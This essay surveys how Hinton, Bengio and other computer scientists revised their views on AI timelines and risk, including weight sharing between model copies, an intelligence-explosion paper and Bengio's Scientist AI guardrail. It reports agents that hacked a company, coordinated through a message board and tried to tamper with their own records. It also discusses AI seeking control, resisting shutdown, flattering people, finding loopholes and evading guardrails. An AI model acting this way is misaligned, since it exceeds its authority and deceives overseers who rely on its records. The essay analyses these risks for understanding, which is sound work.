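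Hinton had already accepted that networks could learn language by themselves. Wright quotes a 2018 lecture in which Hinton said it works much better to start with a system that has no linguistic knowledge. Such a system ends up with plenty, he added, but people didn't put it in. So the fluency of chatbots can't have completely surprised him.

Others who built large models had changed their minds sooner. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the same panel that four or five years earlier, when the best systems began to improve steadily with size, he had realised they were diverging from the way the brain works. Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's who was then at OpenAI, thought neuroscience might still have one, two or three big ideas to offer.

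### Hardware whose knowledge dies with it

Hinton told the panel that his change of mind came that spring as "an epiphany", while he was thinking about analog computation and how to save energy. He had already sent Roger Grosse his worried email in February, so either the date he gave was imprecise or he was worried before the epiphany.

A digital chip stores a connection strength as a string of bits, and its circuits have to keep each bit at exactly 0 or 1, which takes a lot of power. An analog circuit can multiply and add through its physical behavior instead, without handling any bits. Suppose a voltage *V* represents the activity of a unit, and the conductance *G* of a component (how easily current flows through it) represents the strength of a connection. By Ohm's law, the current through the component is *GV*, which is the product the network needs. If several components feed the same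 wire, their currents add up to *G*₁*V*₁ + *G*₂*V*₂ + …, which is the total input to the next unit.

No two analog devices come out of the factory exactly alike. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that a network can learn to work around the quirks of its own device, but is then suited only to that device. Backpropagation is awkward to use on such devices because it needs an accurate description of the calculation the network has just done to work out how each connection contributed to an error. Nobody has that description for a device with unknown quirks.

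Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm of 2022 avoids the problem by running the network forwards twice. On the first run the network receives real data, and each layer adjusts its connections to become more active. On the second it receives false data, such as a picture with the wrong label, and each layer adjusts to become less active. Every layer learns to tell real data from false using only the information available to it, so no error signal has to travel back. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), which builds on Hinton's method, notes that the hardware therefore no longer has to convert analog signals to digital ones to compute a backward pass.

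Hinton called this kind of computing "mortal". In a passage quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024), he wrote that the learned values are useful only on one piece of hardware, so the computation "dies with the hardware". Anyone who has saved a digital model's weights, by contrast, can run them on another machine. The only way for an analog computer to pass on what it had learned would be to teach another one. In the abstract of a later talk, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton describes a younger analog machine learning to mimic the outputs of an older one, and calls education "a slow and painful process".

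Hinton had started with the advantage of analog hardware, its low power use. But the brain is an analog machine of this kind, so it has the same disadvantage. He told the panel at MIT that digital intelligences were probably "just a better form of intelligence", one that could not have evolved because it uses so much energy, so people had to create it.

He also thought that backpropagation scales up much better than any learning method yet found for analog hardware. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* supports the more cautious claim that many brain-inspired methods suit analog hardware but do not necessarily compete with backpropagation on digital machines. Someone may yet find one that does, but digital models would still have the advantage that they can be copied.

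### How copies pool what they learn

Suppose a developer puts 1,000 identical copies of a model on 1,000 computers and gives each copy a different batch of text. Each copy uses backpropagation to calculate a change to each of its connections based on its batch. The computers then share these results, and every copy changes each connection by the average of the 1,000 calculated changes. The copies remain identical, and each has learned something from all 1,000 batches although it read only one.

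This works because any given connection does the same job in every copy. If one copy learns from its text that a particular connection should be slightly stronger, the other 999 can use that information. The connections in two people's brains don't correspond in this way, so they couldn't be usefully averaged even if someone could read them all. People have to put what they know into sentences, and listeners then have to change their own connections until they could say something similar. Hinton gave quantum mechanics as an example, Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. If he learned a lot of it, he said, getting someone else to understand it would be a long and painful process.

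Developers were already training their largest models in roughly this way in 2023. According to Hinton's abstract, this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person. He concludes that big digital systems are probably much better than brains at acquiring knowledge, and that they may soon be far more intelligent than people. The claim about intelligence needs further evidence, since a system could know more than anyone and still reason badly.

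### Thirteen thousand years of talking

A model with a trillion connections, about the number Hinton gave for ChatGPT, would take up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or two terabytes, if each connection's strength were stored in 16 bits. A network link that carries ten billion bits a second could send the whole file in 1,600 seconds, less than half an hour.

A commonly cited estimate for speech is 39 bits a second. At that rate the file would take 1.6 × 10¹³ / 39 ≈ 4.1 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 13,000 years of speaking without a break. Hinton seems to use a similar figure. Jason vs the Noise's *Insight / signal* (2026), from a personal website, attributes to him an estimate of roughly 100 bits a sentence, which is 40 bits a second if a sentence takes two and a half seconds.

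The calculation shows how slowly speech would carry a file, but a file's size is a poor measure of the knowledge in it. Engineers can often cut each connection strength from 16 bits to 4 without making a model much worse, which alone cuts the 13,000 years to about 3,250. Listeners can also use what they already know to infer more than they are told. Telling a child that whales are mammals takes very few bits, but a child who knows about mammals can work out that whales breathe air and feed their young on milk. People also share knowledge in ways other than speech. One author can teach a million readers, and a society can use surgery without everyone learning to operate.

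Digital sharing also has a limit, because only copies of the same model can average their changes. OpenAI's models and Google's have different connections, so averaging their changes would make no more sense than averaging those of two people. One company's model can learn from another's only by imitating what it writes, which is still teaching, though much faster than a conversation.

The most serious omission is how much a learner gets out of each word. Google trained PaLM on several hundred billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 44 million words a year and need more than 11,000 years to read 500 billion. Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of that. Someone impressed by how much PaLM knew could therefore say that it had just read more, and that the brain was still the better learner.

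### Few examples and few connections

Hinton replied to this by telling the MIT panel that people used to make an unfair comparison, asking whether an MIT undergraduate or an untrained network learned more from a small amount of data. The undergraduate won, but she had about 20 years of experience. A fairer comparison is with a trained language model. In few-shot learning, a user describes a new task to the model and includes a few worked examples in the text, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its connections. Hinton said that on such a task there was "not nearly so much difference" between the model and the student. He thought people learn fast because they start with a rich prior, meaning what a learner already believes before seeing the new data, and that a digital system can have a rich prior too.

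Hinton was right that a student shouldn't be compared with an untrained network. However, he cited no measurements, and the model got its prior knowledge from vastly more text than the student has ever read. Few-shot learning shows that a trained network can pick up a new task quickly, but not that a network could develop that ability from a human amount of experience.

Hinton also compared their sizes, telling the New Statesman in May 2023 that ChatGPT had about one trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, of which he thought at least ten trillion store knowledge. Earlier that month, Brown reports, he had said that such models know a thousand times as much as a person. If both claims are right, the model holds 10,000 times as much knowledge per connection as the brain, even counting only the ten trillion connections that store knowledge. He took this as a sign that backpropagation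 might be a better learning method than whatever the brain uses.

These numbers are very rough. There is no agreed unit of knowledge, OpenAI had not published the size of its models, and counting facts misses most of what a brain stores about seeing, walking and recognising faces. But even if he were wrong by a factor of 100, the model would still be 100 times ahead, so the uncertainty doesn't refute his point.

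A better objection is that the brain solves a different problem. A person who lives to 80 has about 2.5 billion seconds of experience and 100 trillion connections, or 40,000 connections for each second. With so many connections for so little experience, the brain gains little from packing knowledge tightly. A language model, by contrast, has far more text than anyone could read and relatively few connections to store it in. Each may learn in a way that suits its own problem. That would still leave reason to doubt that the brain will stay ahead, since developers can keep adding connections to their models.

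### The joke, and the ten months after it

The result Hinton is best known for citing is that Google's PaLM "could actually explain why a joke was funny", as he put it in a public conversation at the University of Toronto with Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* presents this as the turning point in its headline, but the article also gives a second one, his realisation that networks share gigabytes while people share sentences. It quotes "That was the moment I realised that we were history" straight after the second, so he may have meant the sharing rather than the joke.

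Jokes mattered to Hinton because he thinks a program can't explain one without understanding it. In response to critics who call language models glorified autocomplete, he told Rothman that to be really good at predicting the next word, "you have to understand what's being said".

Rothman also describes a test that Hinton made up himself. After Fox News asked him for an interview, Hinton drafted one-line replies for fun and settled on "Fox News is an oxy moron". He asked ChatGPT to explain the joke, and it answered that the sentence implied Fox News was fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it added that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. Hinton was astonished. This was in one way a better test than the jokes Google had published, because he chose the joke himself and could follow up on the answer. But people had probably made the plain oxymoron joke online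 many times, and ChatGPT needed a hint to find the second meaning.

Google described PaLM in April 2022, about ten months before Hinton's email to Grosse, and Hinton could have known about it earlier because he worked there. If the joke alone had persuaded him, he might well have shown some sign of alarm that year. But by his own account, he was still thinking about brain-like hardware in the spring of 2023.

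Hinton may have treated PaLM's performance as a one-off while he still believed the brain had the better method, and come to expect more such results only once he saw why copies of a digital network might learn faster than people. ChatGPT may have mattered more than he suggested at Toronto, since Rothman writes that Hinton grew more uneasy the more he used it. He may also have picked out the joke later because it makes a good story. Any of these explanations would fit the dates better than a sudden conversion by PaLM.

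Hinton was impressed that a language model could explain a joke, but this would count for more if he had said in advance that explaining jokes would be the test. He didn't mention jokes in the remarks that Khatchadourian and Axios reported, and Information Age doesn't report any earlier statement that set such a test. The closest he came to stating a condition was in 2017, when he said that much further progress would probably take entirely new methods. The progress then came while the method he distrusted was still in use.

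### "A couple of months"

LeCun complained that Hinton had been thinking about these things for only a couple of months. That is roughly right about Hinton's comparison between brains and digital machines, but it overlooks what Hinton said about control in 2015. It is fair to be wary of such a recent conclusion, because critics have had little time to find flaws in it. Hinton himself told the New Statesman that he wasn't confident about any of his conclusions, only that there was "not nothing to worry about".

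Hinton, however, had been working on how brains and networks learn since the early 1970s, so he was drawing a new conclusion about a subject he knew very well. His argument is also simple enough for others to check without relying on his judgement. LeCun also tweeted that Hinton's past predictions about jobs had been "totally wrong". If so, that is a reason to put less trust in his predicted dates, but it doesn't affect whether copies of a model can pool what they learn.

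When the New Statesman asked Hinton for the strongest argument against his position, he said the disagreement depended on whether ChatGPT understands what it is saying, and he thought it did. Copies of a model can average their changes whether or not they understand anything. But if he is wrong about understanding, they may be efficiently pooling patterns in text rather than knowledge of the world.

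Hinton said he wasn't alarmed in 2015 because people care most about their children's lifetime. That explanation is honest but doesn't quite fit the date he gave, 2070. According to Rothman, he was raising two young children alone in the mid-1990s, so they would be around 80 by then. He did not claim to have thought the machines would be safe. He had been calm because they seemed far off, so a shorter timeline was enough to alarm him.

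### What he has argued since

After 2023 Hinton said more about why a highly intelligent machine might be dangerous. Brown reports his worry that somebody will give these systems the ability to set their own subgoals, the intermediate steps toward a larger goal. Gaining more control helps with almost any goal, so he thinks such a system would soon adopt it as a subgoal. He told Rothman that the research question is how to prevent AIs from ever wanting to take control, and that nobody knows the answer. In his later abstract he calls this the most urgent question in AI, reasoning that people probably couldn't stop a superintelligent system that did want control. The one exception he had allowed in 2015, a baby controlling its mother, fits this well, because the baby's control comes from how the mother is made and not from an ability to outwit her.

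In 2026 Hinton told a conference in New York that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years, according to Puresource News, a little-known site that does not report how he arrived at the figure. He also expected AI to surpass the best mathematicians within a decade. In 2023 he had told the New Statesman, "My intuition is: we're toast," which is gloomier than giving humanity at least an 80% chance of survival. Either he has become less pessimistic or he was speaking loosely in 2023, though the newer estimate covers only 30 years.

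On 28 September 2026 Hinton, Bengio and 20 others published a paper on what might happen if AI systems took over AI research. Their co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*). In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI speeds up its own progress so much that years of advances take months or less. They focus on software advances because a company can use a better program almost at once, while new chips and data centres take years.

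In 2023, Hinton used copying to explain how one model could know so much. A new paper applies the same idea to the number of researchers one company could have. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers today. The paper estimates that once AI systems can do expert-level research at about today's running costs, a single developer's existing computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. GovAI's summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, explains that this is because developers can copy AI systems and run them in parallel. These AI researchers would then build better systems and so add to their own number.

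Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends on the returns to research effort, which Chan and colleagues call *r*. It is usually defined as the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is 1.5, doubling the effort makes the software 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as efficient. The same chips can then run about 2.8 times as many AI researchers, which is more than the doubling that produced the gain, so progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.8, the software becomes only about 1.7 times as efficient, and progress slows down.

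Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r*, which are based on historical data and range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would reach ten times today's rate within about a year and a half.

The need for computing power to run experiments might well get in the way too. Chan and colleagues report that an explosion driven by software alone looks impossible if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, but nobody knows yet whether they do. They call the evidence preliminary and mixed. Training runs can also take three months or more, and a company with a million AI researchers would still have to wait for them. Chan and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development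 work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March, but Anthropic measured this itself.

They fear that if an explosion did happen, people would lose oversight of the systems doing the research. As a warning, they cite OpenAI's agents that hacked into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. About 1,200 agents were supposed to complete security tests separately, but they coordinated through an improvised message board and tried to tamper with their own records. The authors want governments to require standard reports on how far companies have automated their research, and to develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion. Olson reports that these include ways to pause certain AI work. In 2023 Hinton declined to sign the letter calling for a pause. He may not have changed his mind about that letter, since a government can develop ways to pause AI work without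 pausing any now.

Hinton's view of the timing has changed a great deal. In 2015 he did not expect human-level AI before 2070, and he has now put his name to the claim that people should take seriously the possibility of AI research being fully automated within a few years. Because 22 people agreed on the text, it doesn't show how likely Hinton himself thinks an intelligence explosion is.

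## Yoshua Bengio: from decades or centuries away to 5 to 20 years

In 2023 Bengio gave a range of 5 to 20 years for AI to surpass people, the same as Hinton's. He told TIME that the two of them had reached very similar conclusions without talking to each other. Hinton reached his by comparing brains with digital machines. Bengio had spent years trying to make neural networks capable of deliberate reasoning, and he saw them begin to show it before he had finished.

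### What he expected before ChatGPT

His best-known earlier statement is the TED talk that the New Statesman dated to 2017. He probably gave it at a TEDx event in Montreal in late 2016, since he says AlphaGo's 2016 victory at Go happened "last March". The magazine put his plea to set aside fears next to his remark about the two-year-old, which makes them sound like reassurance about dangerous AI. In the full transcript on Amara, a subtitling site, they are more than ten minutes apart. He mentions fears near the end, after saying that ordinary people can get a sense of how AI works "beyond the math and the jargon", so he seems to have meant that nobody should be afraid to learn about a technical subject.

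The talk does show how far off he thought human-level AI was. A two-year-old knows that a dropped ball will fall, he said, though nobody has taught her Newton's laws. Computers at the time mostly learned from examples labelled by hand, such as millions of pictures marked "cat" or "dog". Bengio thought that learning without such labels, called unsupervised learning, might take several more decades of basic research to solve. Language models also learn without hand-made labels, because the next word in a text serves as the answer. They don't learn about falling balls the way a child does, so his problem is not fully solved, but researchers solved a large part of it within a few years. Bengio had helped to start the method they used. TIME credits him with showing in 2003 that a neural network could learn the patterns of language by predicting the next word.

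Knight (2016) interviewed Bengio for *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* in the year of AlphaGo's victory, and asked whether AI might start improving itself and become hard to control. Bengio answered that nobody built AI that way, and that machines improved very slowly and only in specialised areas. He said researchers were "missing something big", the same words LeCun used in 2023. He also said that to understand language, a machine would have to read a paragraph and answer any question about it reasonably, as a person would, and he thought that was still far off. Seven years later, GPT-4 could do this for most ordinary paragraphs. But Bengio had offered it as a test of understanding, and had not said that a machine that passed would be dangerous.

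In 2016 Bengio's concern was misuse, including military uses and advertising clever enough to manipulate people, but he did not oppose research on longer-term risks. In January 2017 he presented his slides *Creating Human-Level AI* at the Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI, which many of the people making the safety arguments attended. A commenter in the online discussion *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* grouped him with LeCun because both thought advanced AI was far from imminent but approved of people thinking about its safety.

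### Russell's book and the limits of an argument

Bengio read *Human Compatible*, by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, before its publication in 2019. Russell argues that a machine given a goal that doesn't quite match what people want will pursue that goal anyway. He also argues that a very capable machine will be hard to stop, because it can't reach its goal if someone switches it off and so has a reason to resist.

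In a 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio writes that he understood Russell's argument intellectually and that the book made him more aware of the risk. But he still believed that AI research was on a good path and needed only some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He thought loss of control would become relevant only in the distant future. About three years later ChatGPT came out, and he changed his mind within months, although nobody had given him a better argument than Russell's.

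A formula in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also from 2023, helps to explain why. He asks experts to estimate four probabilities. *A* is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company could afford. The other three assume that this has happened. *B* is the chance that someone will tell such an AI to do something catastrophic, *C* the chance that someone's instructions will make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, and *D* the chance that existing defences will protect us. The risk is then roughly

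*A* × [1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *C*)] × (1 − *D*).

Bengio leaves the values to his readers, so the ones here are invented. If *A* is 1%, *B* is 20%, *C* is 10% and *D* is 50%, the risk is 0.14%. Someone who reads Russell and raises *C* to 50% gets 0.3%, which is more than double but still easy to ignore. If the same person then uses a chatbot and raises *A* to 30% as a result, the risk jumps to 9%. Without Russell's argument it would have been 4.2%, so the argument now adds 4.8 percentage points, compared with 0.16 when *A* was 1%.

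The weakness of this defence is that the formula covers only ten years, so it leaves out a catastrophe 50 years away that would be just as bad. Bengio had two reasons for not worrying about the distant case. He expected society to collect many benefits from AI well before then, and he thought human-level AI would probably be so different from existing systems that nobody could design safety measures for it yet. In the FAQ, a skeptic raises a version of the second reason by asking whether anyone could have written airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers, and Bengio replies that he used to think exactly like this. ChatGPT weakened both reasons, because it suggested that there was less time and gave researchers a system that the dangerous ones might resemble.

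### The winter of 2022–23

Bengio first reacted to ChatGPT by looking for its failures. He found that it sometimes wrote incoherent text, and took this as a sign that it was still far from system 2 thinking. Psychologists use "system 1" for fast, intuitive thinking, such as recognising a face, and "system 2" for slow, deliberate thinking, such as multiplying 23 by 47. Bengio thought neural networks were getting good at system 1 but lacked something essential for system 2.

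Within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. He concluded that the best systems had mostly mastered language and were essentially passing the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell from a conversation whether the other party is a machine. He told the New Statesman that he had not expected this to happen for decades. ChatGPT still made things up and contradicted itself, but it could usually produce at least the appearance of reasoning. When GPT-4 came out in March, he thought the progress on system 2 was apparent.

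Unlike Hofstadter's article on GPT-3, Bengio's essay doesn't list the questions he asked, so nobody else can repeat his test or judge how hard it was. He also doesn't cite a formal version of the Turing test.

Bengio was as alarmed by how GPT-4 had improved as by the improvement itself. He thought OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and mainly used more computing power, longer training and more or better data. Several researchers, including Bengio, had argued in print that system 2 reasoning required ingredients that existing models lacked. If GPT-4 reasoned better without any new ingredient, they had at least overstated how much was missing.

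Progress through scale is also easier to predict than scientific discovery. A company with enough money can order more chips, and investors were putting billions of dollars into AI after ChatGPT's success. Bengio also thought he knew roughly what was still missing. He had been working for more than two years on a new way to train large networks that might close the gap, and he told the New Statesman that closing it could take "just a few years". He reasoned in the FAQ that if scale had already brought the systems this far, minor changes to the algorithms might be enough.

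In the FAQ, Bengio raises the objection that researchers have often reached the top of one mountain only to find another behind it, and answers "Very true". He says his concern doesn't depend on scale being enough, because there may or may not be another obstacle, and it would be unwise to bet everyone's safety on one turning up.

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, a type trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said that these models had broken through barriers in reasoning and programming that he and others had expected to last many more years. It was the second time in two years that progress had come sooner than he expected. The models partly supported both his argument before 2023, that bigger chatbots were missing something, and his newer, shorter timeline, since developers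 found a good part of what was missing within two years.

### How large a change the new range implies

In the essay, Bengio estimated with 90% confidence that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away. He had previously thought it was "decades to centuries" away. In the FAQ, he gave the same range for *superhuman* AI, with 95% confidence, and recalled his old estimate as 20 to 100 years. He may not have seen much difference between the two, since he accepted Hinton's argument that digital machines can share what they learn so quickly that human-level AI would soon become superhuman. The difference in confidence suggests that he hadn't calculated either figure very carefully.

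Bengio's old range starts where his new one ends. Suppose he was 90% confident in each range and divided the remaining 10% evenly between earlier and later dates. His probability of human-level AI within 20 years then rose from 5% to 95%, which moved the odds from 1:19 to 19:1. To justify that change, what he saw that winter would have to be 19 × 19 = 361 times as probable if human-level AI was less than 20 years away as if it was further off. Even if he had started at 30%, it would have to be about 44 times as probable.

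Neither chatbot seems strong enough evidence for a change that large. A machine that writes fluently and reasons unevenly is also quite likely if language is easy and reasoning takes another 40 years. Bengio may never have been very confident in his old range, in which case his view changed less than it appears, or his new range may have been too narrow. There is some evidence that it was too narrow, because he also wrote in the FAQ that superhuman AI could take decades, and in 2024 he wrote that progress might stall.

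By 2025, Bengio had better evidence for short timelines. In his talk he cited a study by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. METR found that the length of tasks the best systems could complete, measured by the time a person would need, had been doubling every seven months. Bengio said the trend, if it continued, would reach human level in about five years, though he warned that it covered only one family of tasks. That would be around 2030, near the early end of the range he gave in 2023.

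### From dates to dangers

When Bengio considered what might go wrong on these shorter timelines, he thought first about misuse. Language models had learned a great deal about people and society, and anyone could adapt one to a harmful purpose with a little extra training, at almost no cost and without much skill. He feared this could harm democracy, public safety and national security.

Then he saw how easily a chatbot could become an agent, a program that pursues a goal by taking actions. Auto-GPT, from spring 2023, had a language model plan steps and carry them out on the internet. Bengio had been able to think of chatbots as only answering questions, but now a hobbyist could turn one into the kind of machine Russell had written about. He read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He had already read much of the argument for this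 conclusion four years earlier.

In the essay, he says his concern grew gradually over the winter and spring, and TIME also reports that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. His change of mind was slower than the "epiphany" Hinton described.

### Why he had looked away

Bengio thinks his timeline was also an excuse. In April 2026 he told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he had been "hiding behind the belief" that dangerous AI was far in the future. He had known about the risk of losing control of AI for more than a decade, and one of his students, David Krueger, had pressed him about it. But he was working on making AI smarter, and people want to feel good about their work. He said money wasn't the reason.

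He gives a similar account of how he stopped. He told Wiblin that reason alone is too weak to overcome such a feeling, so a person needs another emotion to counter it, and that his was love for his children. He writes in the 2023 essay about a grandchild who was then 20 months old.

This explanation fits his reaction to Russell's book. A researcher who does not want to face a danger can accept every step of the argument for it as long as the danger seems remote, and after ChatGPT it no longer seemed remote to Bengio. But as Wiblin pointed out to him, explanations of this kind can be used against anyone. Critics say that people who worry about AI have read too much science fiction or want their safety work to matter. Bengio agreed that the arguments still have to be answered one by one, and he had written in 2023 that biases were probably still affecting his own thinking.

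The press made Bengio's distress sound simpler than it was. On 31 May 2023 the BBC ran a headline saying he felt "lost" over his life's work, and the New Statesman repeated it. Bengio says he never told the BBC or anyone else that. He had said that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers and identities on the idea of doing something useful for humanity. He explains that he was reconsidering whether his work matched his values. He didn't deny being upset, and that August he told TIME it was like learning that you had been building a bomb that would kill everyone.

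### His answers to the skeptics

Bengio spent much of the following year arguing with people who had not changed their minds, including LeCun, whom he faced in the Munk Debate in June 2023. In July 2024 he published his replies in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (Bengio, 2024). He mostly relies on the principle that, because the stakes are so high, anyone who concludes there is nothing to worry about needs very strong evidence. He finds that the usual arguments fall well short of that standard.

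Bengio had once thought human-level AI was many decades away. He told people who still thought so that nobody can be sure of that, and that laws and treaties take years or decades to put in place. He agreed that chatbots did not reason or plan as well as people. But AlphaGo already planned better than people at Go, so the missing breakthrough might be a way to combine its planning with GPT-4's knowledge.

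Other critics compared the worry to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because the possible loss is infinite. An infinite loss would make even a one-in-a-trillion risk overwhelming, which seems absurd. Bengio answered that the probabilities are not tiny, citing a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. If such harm killed all eight billion people, a 5% chance would amount to an expected 400 million deaths, so the argument doesn't need an infinite loss. His reply does rely on the 5% estimate, which he said he trusted only to some extent, much as he would trust economists' long-term predictions.

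He also explained why companies could not simply tell an AI to behave. Nobody can write down everything that is unacceptable, so developers would give the system a goal and an approximate list of safety rules. This works when the goal is easy to reach within the rules. When it is hard, the system has to look for loopholes, as a company's lawyers do when they seek profit within the letter of the law, and a very intelligent system would be better than the lawyers at finding them.

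Bengio found his reply about openness painful. Before 2023 it had never occurred to him that some code should not be available to everyone. Now he asked whether scientists should publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus, and suggested that the same answer might apply to human-level AI. Some defenders of open release say that good people would outnumber bad ones, so the good people's AIs would win. Bengio replied that this depends on whether attack is easier than defence. For example, someone can prepare a biological weapon in secret and release it all at once, while the defenders still have to find a cure.

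Together, these replies make a good case that the risk deserves attention and money. They help less in deciding how large the risk is, because one could demand very strong evidence of safety for almost any new technology. A critic could reasonably ask Bengio for stronger evidence of danger before accepting that demand.

### A second change of mind

Goldman (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* that Bengio's optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Three years earlier, he had felt desperate and had no idea how anyone could fix the problem. He now believed there was a technical solution, which he was developing at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in June 2025.

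Bengio had become less pessimistic about whether people could control advanced AI, though his timelines had not lengthened. He told Wiblin that the change came mostly from about eight months of mathematical work, which turned his intuitions into precise conditions for safety. His own argument for safety affected him a great deal, although someone else's argument for danger had barely affected him in 2019. The mathematics may be right, but there is reason to wait for others to check it, since by his own account he once ignored a risk because he wanted to feel good about his research.

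### How Scientist AI is supposed to work

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* set out the proposal, which Bengio calls Scientist AI, in February 2025. He thinks today's training methods give AI systems goals that nobody intended. Systems first learn to imitate people, who want to survive and sometimes lie. They then learn to give answers that people reward, which encourages flattery and cheating. He compares this to training an actor, and wants instead to train a psychologist, who tries to work out why people say what they say.

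The design centers on a program called the Predictor, which receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), LawZero's researchers write this answer as *Q*(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* given the context *x*. It should be as close as possible to what Bayes' rule would give someone who started with reasonable prior beliefs and accounted for all the training data.

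To make this possible, the developers label most of what people have written as a record that somebody said it, and only a small number of statements, such as proven theorems and some scientific measurements, as facts. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The Predictor should treat this as proof only that the company said so. Suppose the Predictor initially gives the product a 50% chance of being safe, and the company would call it safe with probability 0.99 if it were and 0.9 if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is safe rises to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.9), or about 52%. A system that imitates text might repeat the company's claim.

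The other main component is what LawZero calls consequence invariance, which means that the effects of an answer never influence the training. For example, a system's prediction that a bank will fail could lead customers to withdraw their money, causing the bank to fail. If developers rewarded the system for being right, it could learn to manipulate the world by making self-fulfilling predictions. The Predictor is meant to have no preference about what happens.

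The Predictor would first serve as a guardrail. When an ordinary AI agent proposes an action, such as installing a software update, the Predictor estimates the chance of harm, and a separate program blocks the action if the chance is too high. Later, Bengio wants to build an agent from the Predictor by having it estimate which action is most likely to achieve a user's goal while keeping people safe.

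LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises the argument that the Predictor is safe. To cause serious harm, the Predictor would have to coordinate dishonest answers to many separate questions over a long time. Training does not reward such a plan and penalises every false probability the plan requires, so it is extremely unlikely to produce one. LawZero says this conclusion rests on assumptions, which it proposes to test by experiment. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or larger agents built on top of the Predictor.

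### What critics doubt

The last exclusion matters because companies want agents. At Bengio's 2025 talk, an audience member asked what would stop someone from turning the Predictor into an agent. Bengio said people would control whether this happened and he was working on a safe way to do it, but admitted he did not have all the answers.

By April 2026 Bengio had a fuller reply. He expects a clever agent to search for actions that its guardrail wrongly classifies as safe, much as users find prompts that get around a chatbot's restrictions. The Predictor would therefore also estimate the uncertainty of each answer and reject a question when the uncertainty was too high. That should catch many errors. But a neural network produces this estimate too, and the estimate could be too low in the unusual cases that an agent would look for.

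Many questions about harm also have no verified answers. Bengio acknowledges that for most topics of interest, such as what people really want, the Predictor will have only people's statements to learn from. It must infer the truth from whichever explanation best fits those statements, and developers will often have no independent way to check the result.

Two commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a discussion reproduced in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, were more worried about competition. One, who posts as Linch, imagined a war between an army whose AI advises soldiers on where to aim and an army whose AI does the shooting, and expected the second to win. Michael Dickens thought Scientist AI would be more promising if governments first banned superintelligent AI. Without a ban, he expected a few careful people to ask the Predictor whether their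 plans were safe, while many others asked it how to build a superintelligence.

Money is another difficulty. LawZero has raised about $35 million, according to Wiblin's summary, and a full-scale model would cost billions. Bengio says that his method can reuse most existing techniques and might even produce more capable systems. Wiblin doubted this because, if it were true, the leading companies would have good reason to invest in the method themselves. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that the companies were too busy competing to consider a different method. The paper came out two months later, so the first explanation will not hold for long. He also admitted to Goldman that few people who work on catastrophic risk share his optimism.

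Even if the method works, Bengio doesn't think it would make the world safe. He told Wiblin he now thought a small group was probably more likely to use AI to set up a worldwide dictatorship than people were to lose control of AI by accident, partly because he saw a way to prevent the loss of control. An AI with no goals of its own could still be very useful to a dictator, so he wants countries to agree not to use advanced AI to dominate one another.

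## Scott Aaronson, Roger Grosse and Donald Knuth: narrower changes of view

Bengio changed his mind about how soon advanced AI would arrive, and then about how dangerous it was. Other computer scientists saw the same progress but changed their views less. Scott Aaronson, whose main subject is quantum computing, decided that people could do useful work on AI safety after all, but he still thought AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity. Roger Grosse, the Toronto colleague whom Hinton emailed in February 2023, came to think that the risks needed a serious response. Donald Knuth, the author of *The Art of Computer Programming*, changed his mind only about what language models can do.

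### Aaronson's question: what could anyone do about it?

In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), Aaronson replied to Kurzweil's prediction that people would be able to upload their brains to computers by about 2045. He wrote that, if forced to guess, he would expect reaching human-level AI to be "a slog of many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises.

Aaronson's main reason for not working on the subject came from his own field, theoretical computer science, where researchers can often state a problem exactly and still have no idea how to solve it. The best-known example is P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. He had learned to put such questions aside and look for an easier one that somebody would have to answer first. He did the same with how to build human-level AI.

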